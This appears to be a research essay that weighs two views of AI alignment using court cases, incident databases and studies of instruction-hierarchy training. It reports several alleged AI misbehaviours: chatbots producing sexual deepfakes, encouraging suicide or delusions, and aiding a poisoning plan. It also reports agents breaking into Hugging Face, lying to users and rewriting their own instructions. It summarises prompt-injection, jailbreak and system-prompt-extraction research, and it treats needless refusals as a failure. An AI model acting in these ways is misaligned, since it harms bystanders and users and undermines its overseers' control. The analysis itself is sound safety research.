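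| Sepsis treatment | +0.17 | −0.16 | 0.15 → 0.01 |

The newer model's teams treated outsiders better in all three settings and achieved less for the client in each. The trade-off between client and outsider remained, but it shifted in the outsider's favour. If greater capability alone increased conflict failures, the ethics scores should have fallen. The result doesn't hold for every developer, since GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams.

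### Is misuse an alignment problem?

A defender of the single-principal-first view can reply that misuse is a matter for the law and for rules about access to models. Grok gave its users what they asked for. By Christiano's definition, a system that tries to do what a malicious user wants is aligned with that user, and more alignment research of the same kind won't make the user less malicious. X took a similar position in January. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the company's warning that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

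The problem with this reply is that developers already train models to refuse harmful or illegal requests. Shen and colleagues describe such refusals as a frequent part of aligning a model with its developer's specification. If that is alignment work, misuse falls at least partly within alignment.

A defender of the single-principal-first view can answer that the principal in this case is the developer. A chatbot that refuses to undress a stranger in a photo is obeying OpenAI or Google over the user, so its refusal is a success for single-principal alignment. This fairly describes what happened in the Reuters test, and it explains why solving the one-principal problem helps outsiders when the developer wants to protect them. But the defender also concedes something important to the multi-principal view, because the protection of the woman in the photo then depends on the wishes of a company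 she may never have dealt with.

On the strong single-principal-first view, existing institutions should make such companies care. Those institutions had some success with X, which restricted Grok's account within about two weeks of the surge, while governments were threatening action. But by then Grok had posted millions of sexualised images, and eleven months later neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had reached a final decision. Open-weight models are even harder to govern through access rules, because nobody can recall a copy that an attacker has already downloaded.

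## Who complains about AI systems, and who sues?

The multi-principal view predicts that most complaints and lawsuits about AI come from people harmed by someone else's use of it, such as the women whose photographs strangers edited with Grok. The single-principal-first view predicts that most come from people whose own AI failed to do what they needed.

### Federal court opinions

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, examined 559 opinions by US federal judges in disputes involving AI. An opinion is a judge's written explanation of a decision, so it usually records who sued whom and why.

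The researchers searched a government archive in April 2026 for opinions with "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages. They found 727 and discarded 168 in which AI was irrelevant. They developed their categories by hand on small batches of cases, then had GPT-5 sort the rest. In samples of 50 and 70 opinions, the model's labels agreed closely with human ones (a kappa of 0.84 to 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

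The largest group, 217 opinions, concerns people's use of AI in the court process itself, typically to write documents they then filed. Yu and Hutson leave this group out when they count litigants, but it matters here because a lawyer who files a chatbot's misquotation of a case didn't want the misquotation either. The lawyer rarely sues over it, because it is the judge and the other side who complain.

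The other 342 opinions divide as follows, where an "owner" makes or owns an AI system, an "operator" deploys one (the study calls this party the "AI user"), and a "subject" is anyone the system affects.

| Topic | Opinions | Who most often sued whom |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 | Owner against owner 57, owner against operator 39, subject against owner 29 |
| Consumer protection | 86 | Subject against operator 48, subject against owner 46 |
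| Data protection | 43 | Subject against owner 26, subject against operator 14 |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | Subject against owner 15, subject against operator 12 |
| Justice and equity | 22 | Subject against operator 14, subject against owner 7 |
| Anti-competition | 18 | Owner against operator 9 |

One opinion can count under two pairings, which is why the consumer protection pairings add up to more than 86.

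Much of the intellectual property litigation comes from ordinary business rivalry. The payments company WEX, for example, accused HP of infringing its trademark with a competing AI product. Companies fought over trademarks and patents long before AI, so the 57 opinions in disputes between owners provide almost no evidence about what makes alignment hard.

The category of subjects merges chatbot users with bystanders, so its counts are less useful than they look. One subject was a customer who had used an app to alter photographs and accused its maker of storing measurements of the user's face. Others were outsiders, including music publishers whose lyrics Anthropic had allegedly used for training and job applicants who said that Workday's hiring software was biased against people over 40. Another was an investor, a pension fund that accused Oracle of exaggerating its AI.

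Separating users from bystanders still wouldn't be enough. If the employers who bought Workday's software wanted unbiased screening, any bias failed them too, just as Ted's résumé screener failed him. In a case against Uber, a machine-learning model had allegedly flagged a ride as high-risk for sexual assault, but nobody reassigned the driver or warned the passenger. If that is true, the model worked as intended and the company failed to act on its output.

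The 15 harmful-conduct opinions against owners and the 12 against operators therefore can't yet be counted as evidence for either view. Someone would have to reread them and record whether the plaintiff used the system and whether the system did what its operator wanted.

### Newer lawsuits

Court opinions also lag behind events. In GW Today's *A Database from GW Law Informs Users on Litigation Relating to AI*, the database's creator warns that anyone who waits for a published decision might be a year or two behind. *DAIL*, the database run by George Washington University's Ethical Tech Initiative, follows cases from the first complaint.

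AI lawsuits became much more common in 2025. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026), which summarises an analysis published on the legal site JD Supra, counts 168 federal cases: 7 in 2022, 19 in 2023, 22 in 2024, 94 in 2025 and 26 in early 2026. OpenAI was a defendant in 71 of the 168. J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) uses a different count and reports 42 new AI lawsuits between April and June 2026, 35 percent more than in the previous quarter.

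Part of this growth must come from wider use of AI, and part may come from cheaper litigation. *Pro Se Automation* reports that people without lawyers brought 16.8 percent of federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-run average of 11 percent, and that AI use in complaints was increasing. Those figures cover all civil cases, but chatbots that draft complaints also make it easier to sue the companies that sell chatbots.

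*AI Litigation Roundup* (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026) reports that copyright is still the largest category of AI litigation by number of cases and money at stake. *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024), a running tally, listed 51 copyright suits in the United States and 24 elsewhere by 16 September 2025, and has grown since.

An anonymous post on The AI Beacon used the George Washington database to sort 49 cases, apparently all against OpenAI. Authors filed 19 and news or media publishers filed 12. Five cases concerned privacy, two concerned defamation, and four suits in California alleged that ChatGPT's design had harmed users. The tally is too small and too poorly documented to represent AI litigation as a whole, but its copyright results are consistent with the other counts.

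Suits by novelists whose books trained a model may be weaker evidence for the multi-principal view than they first appear. The sorting rule classes the harm as a conflict failure because the complaint would remain even if the model obeyed every instruction perfectly. But the complaint is usually about how the developer got its training data, and the deployed model may never have done anything to the novelist.

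In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for example, a judge ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that this use did not excuse downloading and keeping pirated copies. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works. Record labels' suits against the music generators Suno and Udio have ended in settlements and licensing deals. Critch's argument is compatible with companies fixing harms that are clearly one party's responsibility, as these are, so copyright is a poor test of it.

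Ryan and colleagues also report a shift from suing developers towards suing operators. Website visitors allege that businesses recorded their chatbot conversations, or passed them to outside vendors, without consent. A chatbot that does this serves the operator at the user's expense, so these visitors are making a multi-principal complaint.

### Thirteen complaints against OpenAI

On 13 and 14 October 2026, plaintiffs filed 13 complaints against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists eight from state attorneys general, four from private plaintiffs in San Francisco and one proposed class action on behalf of children. Only the class action went to federal court, so a count limited to federal cases, like the 168 above, would miss the other 12.

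A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and OpenAI disputes these. The table sorts them on the assumption that they are true.

| Allegation | Plaintiffs | Who was harmed | Class under the sorting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice | States | Users | Competence failure |
| It encouraged delusions or suicide | States and three private plaintiffs | Users | Failure toward the user, or conflict failure if OpenAI knowingly accepted the harm |
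| It used flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent | States and private plaintiffs | Users | Conflict failure, if OpenAI wanted this |
| It helped users plan violence | States and James Gates | Third parties | Conflict failure, with the user giving the orders |
| OpenAI took children's data without valid consent | States and the class action | Young users | Conflict failure |
| OpenAI's agents broke into other companies, lied to users and rewrote their own instructions | States | Third parties and users | Intent failure |
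| OpenAI misled the public about safety | States | Parents and other customers | Depends on the underlying harm |

The bad advice is the easiest to classify, because a user who asks about a symptom wants a correct answer and OpenAI has no obvious reason to want otherwise.

Cases involving suicide and delusions are harder to classify. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly led him, unprompted, into conversations about life as suffering. Two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of conversation with ChatGPT caused psychosis. If ChatGPT did lead Habib into those conversations unprompted, it failed him and presumably OpenAI as well, since no company would want that outcome.

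The same lawyers also say that OpenAI designs its models to manipulate users' emotions and keep them talking. If a court agreed, the deaths and breakdowns would look more like a known side effect of something OpenAI wanted. The suits, which are partly about GPT-4o, therefore contain both readings of the GPT-4o episode. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes an earlier group of lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

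The allegations about data fit the multi-principal view better. *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children’s Data* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a 12-year-old girl who first asked ChatGPT about dinner and homework and later shared selfies because she was worried about acne. Her mother alleges that the chatbot's memory, follow-up questions and imitation of users' style encourage children to reveal more. She also alleges that OpenAI builds profiles of children and trains its models on what they disclose, according to *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). She wants eligible children to receive OpenAI shares or their cash value.

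If OpenAI wanted that data, a more obedient model would collect it more efficiently. But the criticized features also help the user. A girl asking about acne gets better advice from a chatbot that asks a follow-up question and remembers her answer, so her interests and OpenAI's may conflict over who keeps the photograph but not over the conversation.

The rogue agents are the clearest example of an intent failure in the complaints. The states suing OpenAI rely on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not wanted its agents to carry out. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that one state used the phrase "cyberhacking agents" in its lawsuit, and that Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Iowa made OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate count. OpenAI replied that it is reviewing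 what it calls "misaligned models" and has found nothing close to the July incident.

Under the sorting rule, the Hugging Face break-in belongs with the false police tip, because it would not have happened if the agents had done what OpenAI wanted. Sorting complaints by victim would put it under conflict instead, since Hugging Face was an outsider.

The states' main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. That charge gives little reason to prefer either view, because a company can exaggerate the safety of a chatbot whether it misunderstands its users or exploits them.

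The eight state complaints should count as roughly one observation, because the states coordinated their filings, hired the same outside lawyers and used long identical passages. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had already sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a further suit with similar allegations.

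OpenAI defends itself partly with usage figures. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's figures that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. The low average is some evidence against the charge that ChatGPT makes most teenagers dependent, but a small group could still be talking to it for hours. OpenAI also points to the version for teenagers that it released in August, after many of the alleged incidents.

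### What courts have found so far

Courts and tribunals have made few findings about chatbots. One of the clearest is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a traveller whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount after booking, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. A tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars. A comment on Remmelt's *Twelve lawsuits against OpenAI* describes the outcome as Air Canada having to comply with a refund policy its chatbot had made up.

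Neither Air Canada nor the traveller wanted a false answer, so the chatbot failed them both. Air Canada then resisted paying and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline's interests now conflicted with its customer's, but not because the chatbot had obeyed the airline. *Moffatt* is therefore a good example of what the single-principal-first view predicts, even though the dispute went to a tribunal.

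*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns a much graver harm but produced a narrower ruling. A user of a Character.AI chatbot died by suicide, and the family sued the developer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims of wrongful death and product liability proceed and rejected, at that stage, the argument that chatbot output is always protected speech. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death. Ryan and colleagues report that Character.AI and Google have reached several settlements over harm to users since January 2026. Settlements compensate families without establishing whether a chatbot malfunctioned or worked as designed.

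In *Walters v. OpenAI*, an early case about harm to an outsider, a man sued for defamation over false statements ChatGPT had made about him to someone else. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the recipient knew the statements were fabricated and never republished them. In a similar pending case in Minnesota, the company LTL LED says that Google's AI summary falsely stated publicly that a state attorney general was suing the company.

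The plaintiffs in both cases are third parties, but the alleged failures are mistakes. Someone who asks a chatbot about a company wants the truth, and Google gains nothing from a false report of a lawsuit. Counting every third-party plaintiff as evidence for the multi-principal view would therefore overstate the case for it.

### When someone else was using the chatbot

The multi-principal view has firmer support in suits by people who say a chatbot someone else was using helped hurt them. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* reports that most product liability suits against generative AI companies concern a user who died, but newer ones concern third parties harmed by a user. A growing number involve deepfakes and nonconsensual intimate images, the kind of harm Grok did to strangers.

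Gates, one of the October plaintiffs, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Bernard and Hendrix date the filing to 14 October, although Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* places it in early November. According to the complaint, his wife asked about a poisonous plant and said she was trying to protect herself from him. When she asked whether the plant would appear in an autopsy report, ChatGPT allegedly replied that she was "asking it for exactly the right reason". Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police.

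The classification depends on facts that no court has established. If she wanted help with a poisoning and got it, the chatbot served her at her husband's expense. Gates also alleges that ChatGPT fed her delusions that he was spying on her. If so, the chatbot may have failed both of them, since she would have been better off without a groundless fear. If OpenAI had trained the model to refuse help with poisoning and her cover story got around that training, the chatbot failed OpenAI too.

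More such suits are under way. Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge let a case over a murder-suicide go ahead despite a similar suit in state court. Law360 also reports that a widow sued OpenAI in May over a shooting. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* calls the Gates case the tenth homicide that ChatGPT has been accused of abetting in less than two years, although Gates survived. The total counts accusations rather than proven causes, and it is small for a product with more than a billion users.

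### Complaints outside court

Outside court, more of the complaints come from users dissatisfied with their own AI. WIRED reported in October 2025 that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had received 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT. Most were about everyday problems, such as an unsatisfactory essay or a subscription that was hard to cancel, and a handful described delusions or paranoia. In the essay complaint, the AI failed the person instructing it. The subscription complaint is a conflict between the company and its customer rather than an AI failure.

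The 3,607 incidents that Reward Hacking in the Wild gathered from developers' forums are even more skewed in this direction. Nearly all involve an agent doing something its own user didn't want, partly because the paper searched for such cases. People harmed by someone else's coding agent are also unlikely to post about it on GitHub, and may not know that an agent was involved.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, covers both sides better. Yu and Hutson compared a March 2026 copy of it with the court opinions:

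| Incident category | Incidents | Comparable court opinions |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | No clear counterpart |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | Spread over several topics |
| Discrimination and unequal performance across groups | 147 | 22 on justice and equity |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 84 | No clear counterpart |
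| Privacy and security | 76 | 43 on data protection, defined differently |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 2 | The closest match to 135 on intellectual property |

Most of the 261 system failures are probably failures toward whoever gave the instructions, even when someone else was hurt. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, for example, has also failed its operator. The 277 fraud and disinformation cases are mostly conflict failures, because the system does what the fraudster asked. On this rough reading, the two classes are almost equally common in the database. The comparison leaves out discrimination and privacy cases, which could belong to either class.

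The database is also a biased sample, because it includes only incidents that somebody has published a report about, and a fake video of a politician attracts more reporters than a spreadsheet error. Still, the contrast with the courts is large. Copyright and patents dominate the court opinions but hardly appear among the incidents, and the largest group of incidents has no clear counterpart in court.

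### Why court records mislead

A harm reaches court only if it fits an existing legal claim. Chelle and Ahmad (2026), in *How U.S. Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*, find that judges rely on traditional doctrines, and Yu and Hutson conclude that federal outcomes depend more on which harms existing statutes recognise than on where AI causes harm. Negligence law usually requires an injury that has already happened, so a company would usually have no negligence claim if a coding agent nearly deleted its database.

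Some statutes favour particular plaintiffs. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their facial measurements without consent, and 23 of the 25 opinions on biometric technology concern privacy. Discrimination is harder to litigate because plaintiffs often have to show intent, which is difficult when an opaque model made the decision. This helps explain why there are 147 incidents of discrimination and unequal performance but only 22 opinions on justice and equity. Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from many claims over what their users post. In *Force v. Facebook*, it blocked a suit over recommendations of content linked to terrorism before the court could consider whether the algorithm had caused harm.

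Contracts also keep some customers out of court, because many companies' terms of service require them to take disputes to arbitration, a private process that leaves no court opinion. Bystanders never accepted the terms, so they can go straight to court. Yu and Hutson list arbitration among the recurring ways defendants keep cases from being decided on their merits. The mother in the children's data case argues that OpenAI's terms are void for minors. If she is right, the children might also be free from any limits on lawsuits that the terms contain.

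Money also affects who sues. A publisher can pay lawyers for years in the hope of winning thousands of dollars per book. A customer who loses an afternoon's work to a bad answer would pay more for a lawyer's first letter than the work was worth. *Moffatt* reached a decision because British Columbia has an inexpensive tribunal for small claims.

Because of these filters, the smaller group of harmed people can file most of the lawsuits. Suppose that AI systems harm 1,000 customers and 100 outsiders, and that 1 percent of the customers and 20 percent of the outsiders sue. That gives 10 customers and 20 outsiders, so outsiders make up two thirds of the plaintiffs but only one eleventh of the people harmed.

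Legal incentives also affect what plaintiffs allege. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a wrongful death suit filed in August 2025, an amended complaint added claims of intentional misconduct to seek punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. Consumer protection laws likewise give states a reason to allege that a company deceived the public. A family whose child died would have reason to allege that the company put growth first, whether the death resulted from that or from a chatbot's mistake.

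### Which pattern survives

After these corrections, the dominance of copyright owners among the plaintiffs is no longer evidence for the multi-principal view. Copyright owners have a well-defined legal right and the money to enforce it, and their complaint is usually about the training data. The corrections also exclude the 57 disputes between AI owners.

Many of the injured people who sue are users, even though arbitration clauses and the option to cancel a subscription should reduce lawsuits by customers. Users and their families bring most of the suits over deaths, and this is clearer when state courts, which the federal counts leave out, are included. Customers are even more prominent outside court, where complaining is easier. If the only question is who complains, the single-principal-first view does somewhat better.

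The users' reasons, however, support the multi-principal view. Most allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to hold their attention or take their data, which is a conflict between developer and user. Few allege only that it malfunctioned. These allegations are some evidence of a conflict, because plaintiffs couldn't make them plausible if companies had no interest in attention or data. But they are weaker evidence than the number of complaints suggests, because plaintiffs have a legal incentive to make them.

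Suits by people like Gates also survive, because no reading of the law requires people to have created a chatbot before they can sue over it. But there are few such suits so far, and if the developer had told its model to refuse, many of the alleged harms would also count as failures to follow the developer's instructions.

Together, the complaints have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Giving the users' allegations more weight would risk counting the same evidence twice, because many of them concern GPT-4o, whose history has already counted slightly in favour of the multi-principal view. A trial could establish whether OpenAI knew that a feature harmed users and kept it because it brought them back, and a finding on that would be stronger evidence than another dozen complaints alleging it. Ryan and colleagues expected major rulings in the product liability cases in late 2026.

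## Does training models to rank instructions reduce failures?

Developers try to prevent some of the harm that leads to lawsuits by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. Both views predict that models will learn a ranking that people agree on, so the test is how much the training reduces failures in deployment.

### How the training works

OpenAI researchers Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They traced prompt injections and similar attacks to one weakness: models often gave a system prompt no more weight than text from a user or a stranger. They ranked the system prompt first, the user second and tool output, such as search results, last.

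OpenAI has since added a level, so its order is now system, developer, user, tool. The system message comes from OpenAI itself, and the developer is the business that builds a product (the operator in the airline example).

A model that ignored all lower-ranked text would be useless, because users' requests are lower-ranked text. Wallace and colleagues therefore separated lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones from those that don't. A chatbot told to sell cars should agree to speak Spanish, but shouldn't become a gardening helper because a user tells it to.

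To teach a model to follow compatible instructions, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces and placed the pieces at different priority levels. The model had to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. When instructions were incompatible, it had to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or refuse if no sensible answer remained.

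After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract its system prompt improved by 63 percent. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, rose by more than 30 percent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. But the model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives a simple example of conflicting instructions. An operator tells a chatbot to act as a maths tutor and help without giving away the answer. A student asks it for just the answer to x² + 2x + 1 = 0.

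Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a rule about sets of replies. The model starts with every possible reply and works down from the highest-ranked source:

acceptable replies = replies still acceptable ∩ replies the next source allows, unless nothing would be left

The operator told the model to help with the equation without stating that x = −1, but the student demands that it state this. No reply can satisfy both, so the model drops the student's demand. It can still point out that the equation factors into (x + 1)(x + 1) = 0 and ask which value of x makes the product zero. If the student had asked only for help in Spanish, the model should have used Spanish, because it could have done so while following the operator's instruction.

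The same rule works with any ranking of sources, so a model that follows it perfectly may still be using a ranking that students, or anyone else, would reject.

### Rewards and refusals

IH-Challenge, released by OpenAI in March 2026, is a set of reinforcement learning tasks that train models to obey the higher-ranked instruction when instructions conflict. The tasks are deliberately easy, such as answering only "yes" or "no", so that a failure probably means the model followed the wrong source. A short program checks whether each reply obeyed the higher-ranked instruction, because an AI judge might make mistakes that the model could learn to exploit.

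A second model writes the conflicting message, tests it on the model being trained and revises it based on the result. The conflicts therefore get harder as the model being trained improves.

Refusal is an easy way to cheat at this game, since a model that won't discuss passwords will never leak one. Guo and colleagues included tasks that look forbidden but aren't. In one, the model has a password that its instructions describe as not confidential, and it fails if it won't reveal it. The researchers then repeated the training without these tasks:

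| Average score | With the harmless tasks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the higher-ranked instruction in a conflict | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Avoids needless refusals | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Safety | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations | 77.3% | 61.3% |

Anyone who measured only obedience and safety would have picked the worse model, so a high score on an instruction-hierarchy benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model refuses harmless requests.

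Training on the full set of tasks raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 benchmarks from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. With a safety policy in the system prompt, its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent. This condition matters because the training made the model better at following a policy that somebody else had to write. Grok with the same training would still have undressed strangers in photographs if xAI's instructions had allowed it.

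The improvement also held up against human attackers. Guo and colleagues paid 127 remote workers to make the models break higher-ranked instructions, with a bonus for success. The workers succeeded in 36.2 percent of their assignments against the original model and 11.7 percent against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per assignment against the trained model (52 compared with 33).

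Training the model to rank instructions made it slightly worse in ordinary use. On questions typical of ChatGPT conversations, its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71 to 66 percent, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 46 to 40 percent.

The gains also depended on whose instructions conflicted. In multi-turn conversations, compliance rose from 84 to 95 percent when the user contradicted the system message and from 83 to 95 percent when the user contradicted the operator. It stayed at 86 percent when the operator contradicted the system message.

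The last result doesn't clearly support the multi-principal view. The conflict is between two companies, but OpenAI had fixed the order for that pair too, so rank was not in dispute. The result may instead reflect training data with fewer conflicts of this kind, because the lower-ranked message usually comes from a user or a tool.

### How often current models comply

The broadest comparison is *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, July 2026), which ran 32 model configurations through 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. McCauley, Kan and Martin all work for HiddenLayer, an AI security company with a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. On average, models passed more than 96 percent of the tasks without a conflict, so general inability doesn't explain the failures.

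| Average compliance | User contradicts the system prompt | Tool output contradicts the user |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 configurations | 84.6% | 69.6% |
| 19 closed models | 88.7% | 79.3% |
| 13 open-weight models | 78.6% | 55.5% |

These averages count an old open-weight model as much as a popular closed one, so they don't describe the typical conversation. Individual models' overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every conflicting instruction in tool output. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7 percent when users contradicted the system prompt but only 61.2 percent when tool output contradicted the user, so a good score on one kind of conflict doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

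Operators can improve compliance without retraining the model. On a subset of the conflicts with users, average compliance rose from 78.3 to 93.2 percent when the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. An even stricter prompt, which also required an exact form of refusal, scored 85.0 percent. Some models may have kept the original rule but failed because they worded the refusal differently.

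The benefit of warnings about tool output varied more between models. Average compliance rose from 63.4 percent with no warning to 69.3 percent with a brief one and 76.2 percent with a detailed one. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0 to 88.9 percent, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite started at almost the same level and reached only 35.2 percent, so an operator can't tell from a low starting score whether a warning will work.

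Many of the failures involving tool output were also fairly harmless. Models followed the instruction ranking 94.0 percent of the time on tests of whether they would close other people's support tickets, but only 45.9 percent of the time when the tool output told them to change the language of their reply. McCauley and colleagues mostly chose requests that are harmless on their own, to test ranking separately from general safety, so the average failure rate of about 30 percent does not measure how often models act dangerously.

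### Is a more capable model enough?

If ranking instructions were a skill like any other, larger models should be better at it. Three studies allow comparisons within model families, although they measure compliance differently.

Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, tested instruction conflicts in six languages. They divided each model's score with conflicting instructions by its score without them, to adjust for how well it does the underlying task. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, report unadjusted accuracy on an established benchmark.

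Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, measured how much more often a model follows an instruction when it is in the system prompt rather than the user's message. They first put pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to write in JSON (a data format) and to write in plain prose, in the user's message. They then moved one instruction from each pair to the system prompt.

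| Model family | Sizes compared | Change as size increases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Nano, Mini, full model | Rises sharply, to above 95% | Moon and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 | E2B, E4B, 31B | System prompt's added effect: −3, +19, +45 points | Balp-Straffon and colleagues |
| Mistral | 8 to 24 billion parameters | Rises modestly | Moon and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | 3 to 70 billion | Nearly flat | Moon and colleagues |
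| Qwen3 | 4 and 30 billion | Falls | Moon and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | 4, 8 and 14 billion | Rises: 32%, 35%, 41% | Zheng and colleagues |

The fall in Qwen is weak evidence because it is based on two models, and the larger one uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Zheng and colleagues compared three Qwen3 models that use all their parameters and found a modest rise.

Llama is a better example of a model that can follow instructions but often doesn't when they conflict. Larger Llama models did the tasks better without a conflict, but kept about the same share of that performance under conflict as smaller ones. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10 percent of conflicts, less often than when both instructions were in the user's message. Every model in their study complied at least 94 percent of the time without a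 conflict, so Llama was able to follow the instructions.

On four of the conflicts, adjusting Llama's internal activity as it wrote raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13 to 53 percent. The model was able to comply, but its training hadn't led it to do so when a user disagreed.

A small amount of training can improve scores more than a large increase in model size. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 7,000 examples, half of which contained a conflict. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 34 to 57 percent, while an untrained model more than three times its size scored 48 percent. For both untrained scores, the prompt included a reminder that the system prompt takes precedence.

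The newer Qwen3.6, with 35 billion parameters, complicates this result. It scored 71 percent without the reminder and 91 percent with it, and the extra training added less than 2 points. Perhaps a reminder of the ranking is enough for a sufficiently capable model, or perhaps Qwen's developers had already trained this one on similar conflicts. The sharp rise in the GPT-5 family could also reflect either capability or training, because OpenAI has worked on hierarchy training since 2024.

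More capable models probably benefit more from training to rank instructions but still need it. The order in which to rank sources of instructions is a convention, so a model has to get it from its training or prompt before applying it.

### Three ways to fail

A model that gives the student the answer may have overlooked the operator's rule, noticed the rule but decided that the student outranks the operator, or ranked them correctly and written "x = −1" anyway. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) used models' written reasoning to tell these failures apart. They also inserted up to eight harmless exchanges between the two conflicting instructions.

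The main cause of failure varied by model. Qwen3.6's failures on formatting rules came mostly from ranking the instructions wrongly in short conversations, but in longer ones it increasingly missed the higher-ranked instruction. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety tasks, it had usually reasoned correctly and then written a reply that broke the rule.

In a separate demonstration, the system prompt told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7 percent of the time when one exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet when asked whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it almost always answered correctly.

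Only a wrong ranking is clearly an authority failure. A model that has lost track of the operator's rule hasn't ranked anyone, so this is a competence failure, and both views expect such failures to decline as models get better at long conversations. The third kind resembles the apparent intent failures in the cybersecurity tests, where models noted a rule and then broke it. But in one of Kariyappa and Suh's examples, the model reveals a protected word while carrying out the user's request, which looks more like carelessness than a rival goal. Their classification is also only as reliable as the written reasoning it is based on.

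This diagnosis suggests remedies that don't require retraining. When Kariyappa and Suh had models check and rewrite their own drafts, violations of formatting rules fell by 81 to 99 percent, but typical replies took 48 percent longer. This remedy was less effective against an attacker that learned from each attempt. With GPT-5.3, the better of two monitoring methods cut violations by 86 percent for fixed attacks but by only 45 percent for adaptive ones.

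### Prompt injection in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the company's newest defence against prompt injection, which involves training an AI attacker, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded, while the defenders earned one when they resisted the attack and finished their original task. GPT-Red could break nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5, so the company used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

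GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. One class of attack that worked more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 now works less than 10 percent of the time. OpenAI also tested for excessive refusals and found the model's normal abilities unaffected.

Attacks through tools still succeed more often. These attacks arrive in emails, web pages, files and other material that an agent reads while it works. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates of 3.77 percent against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna, the three GPT-5.6 models.

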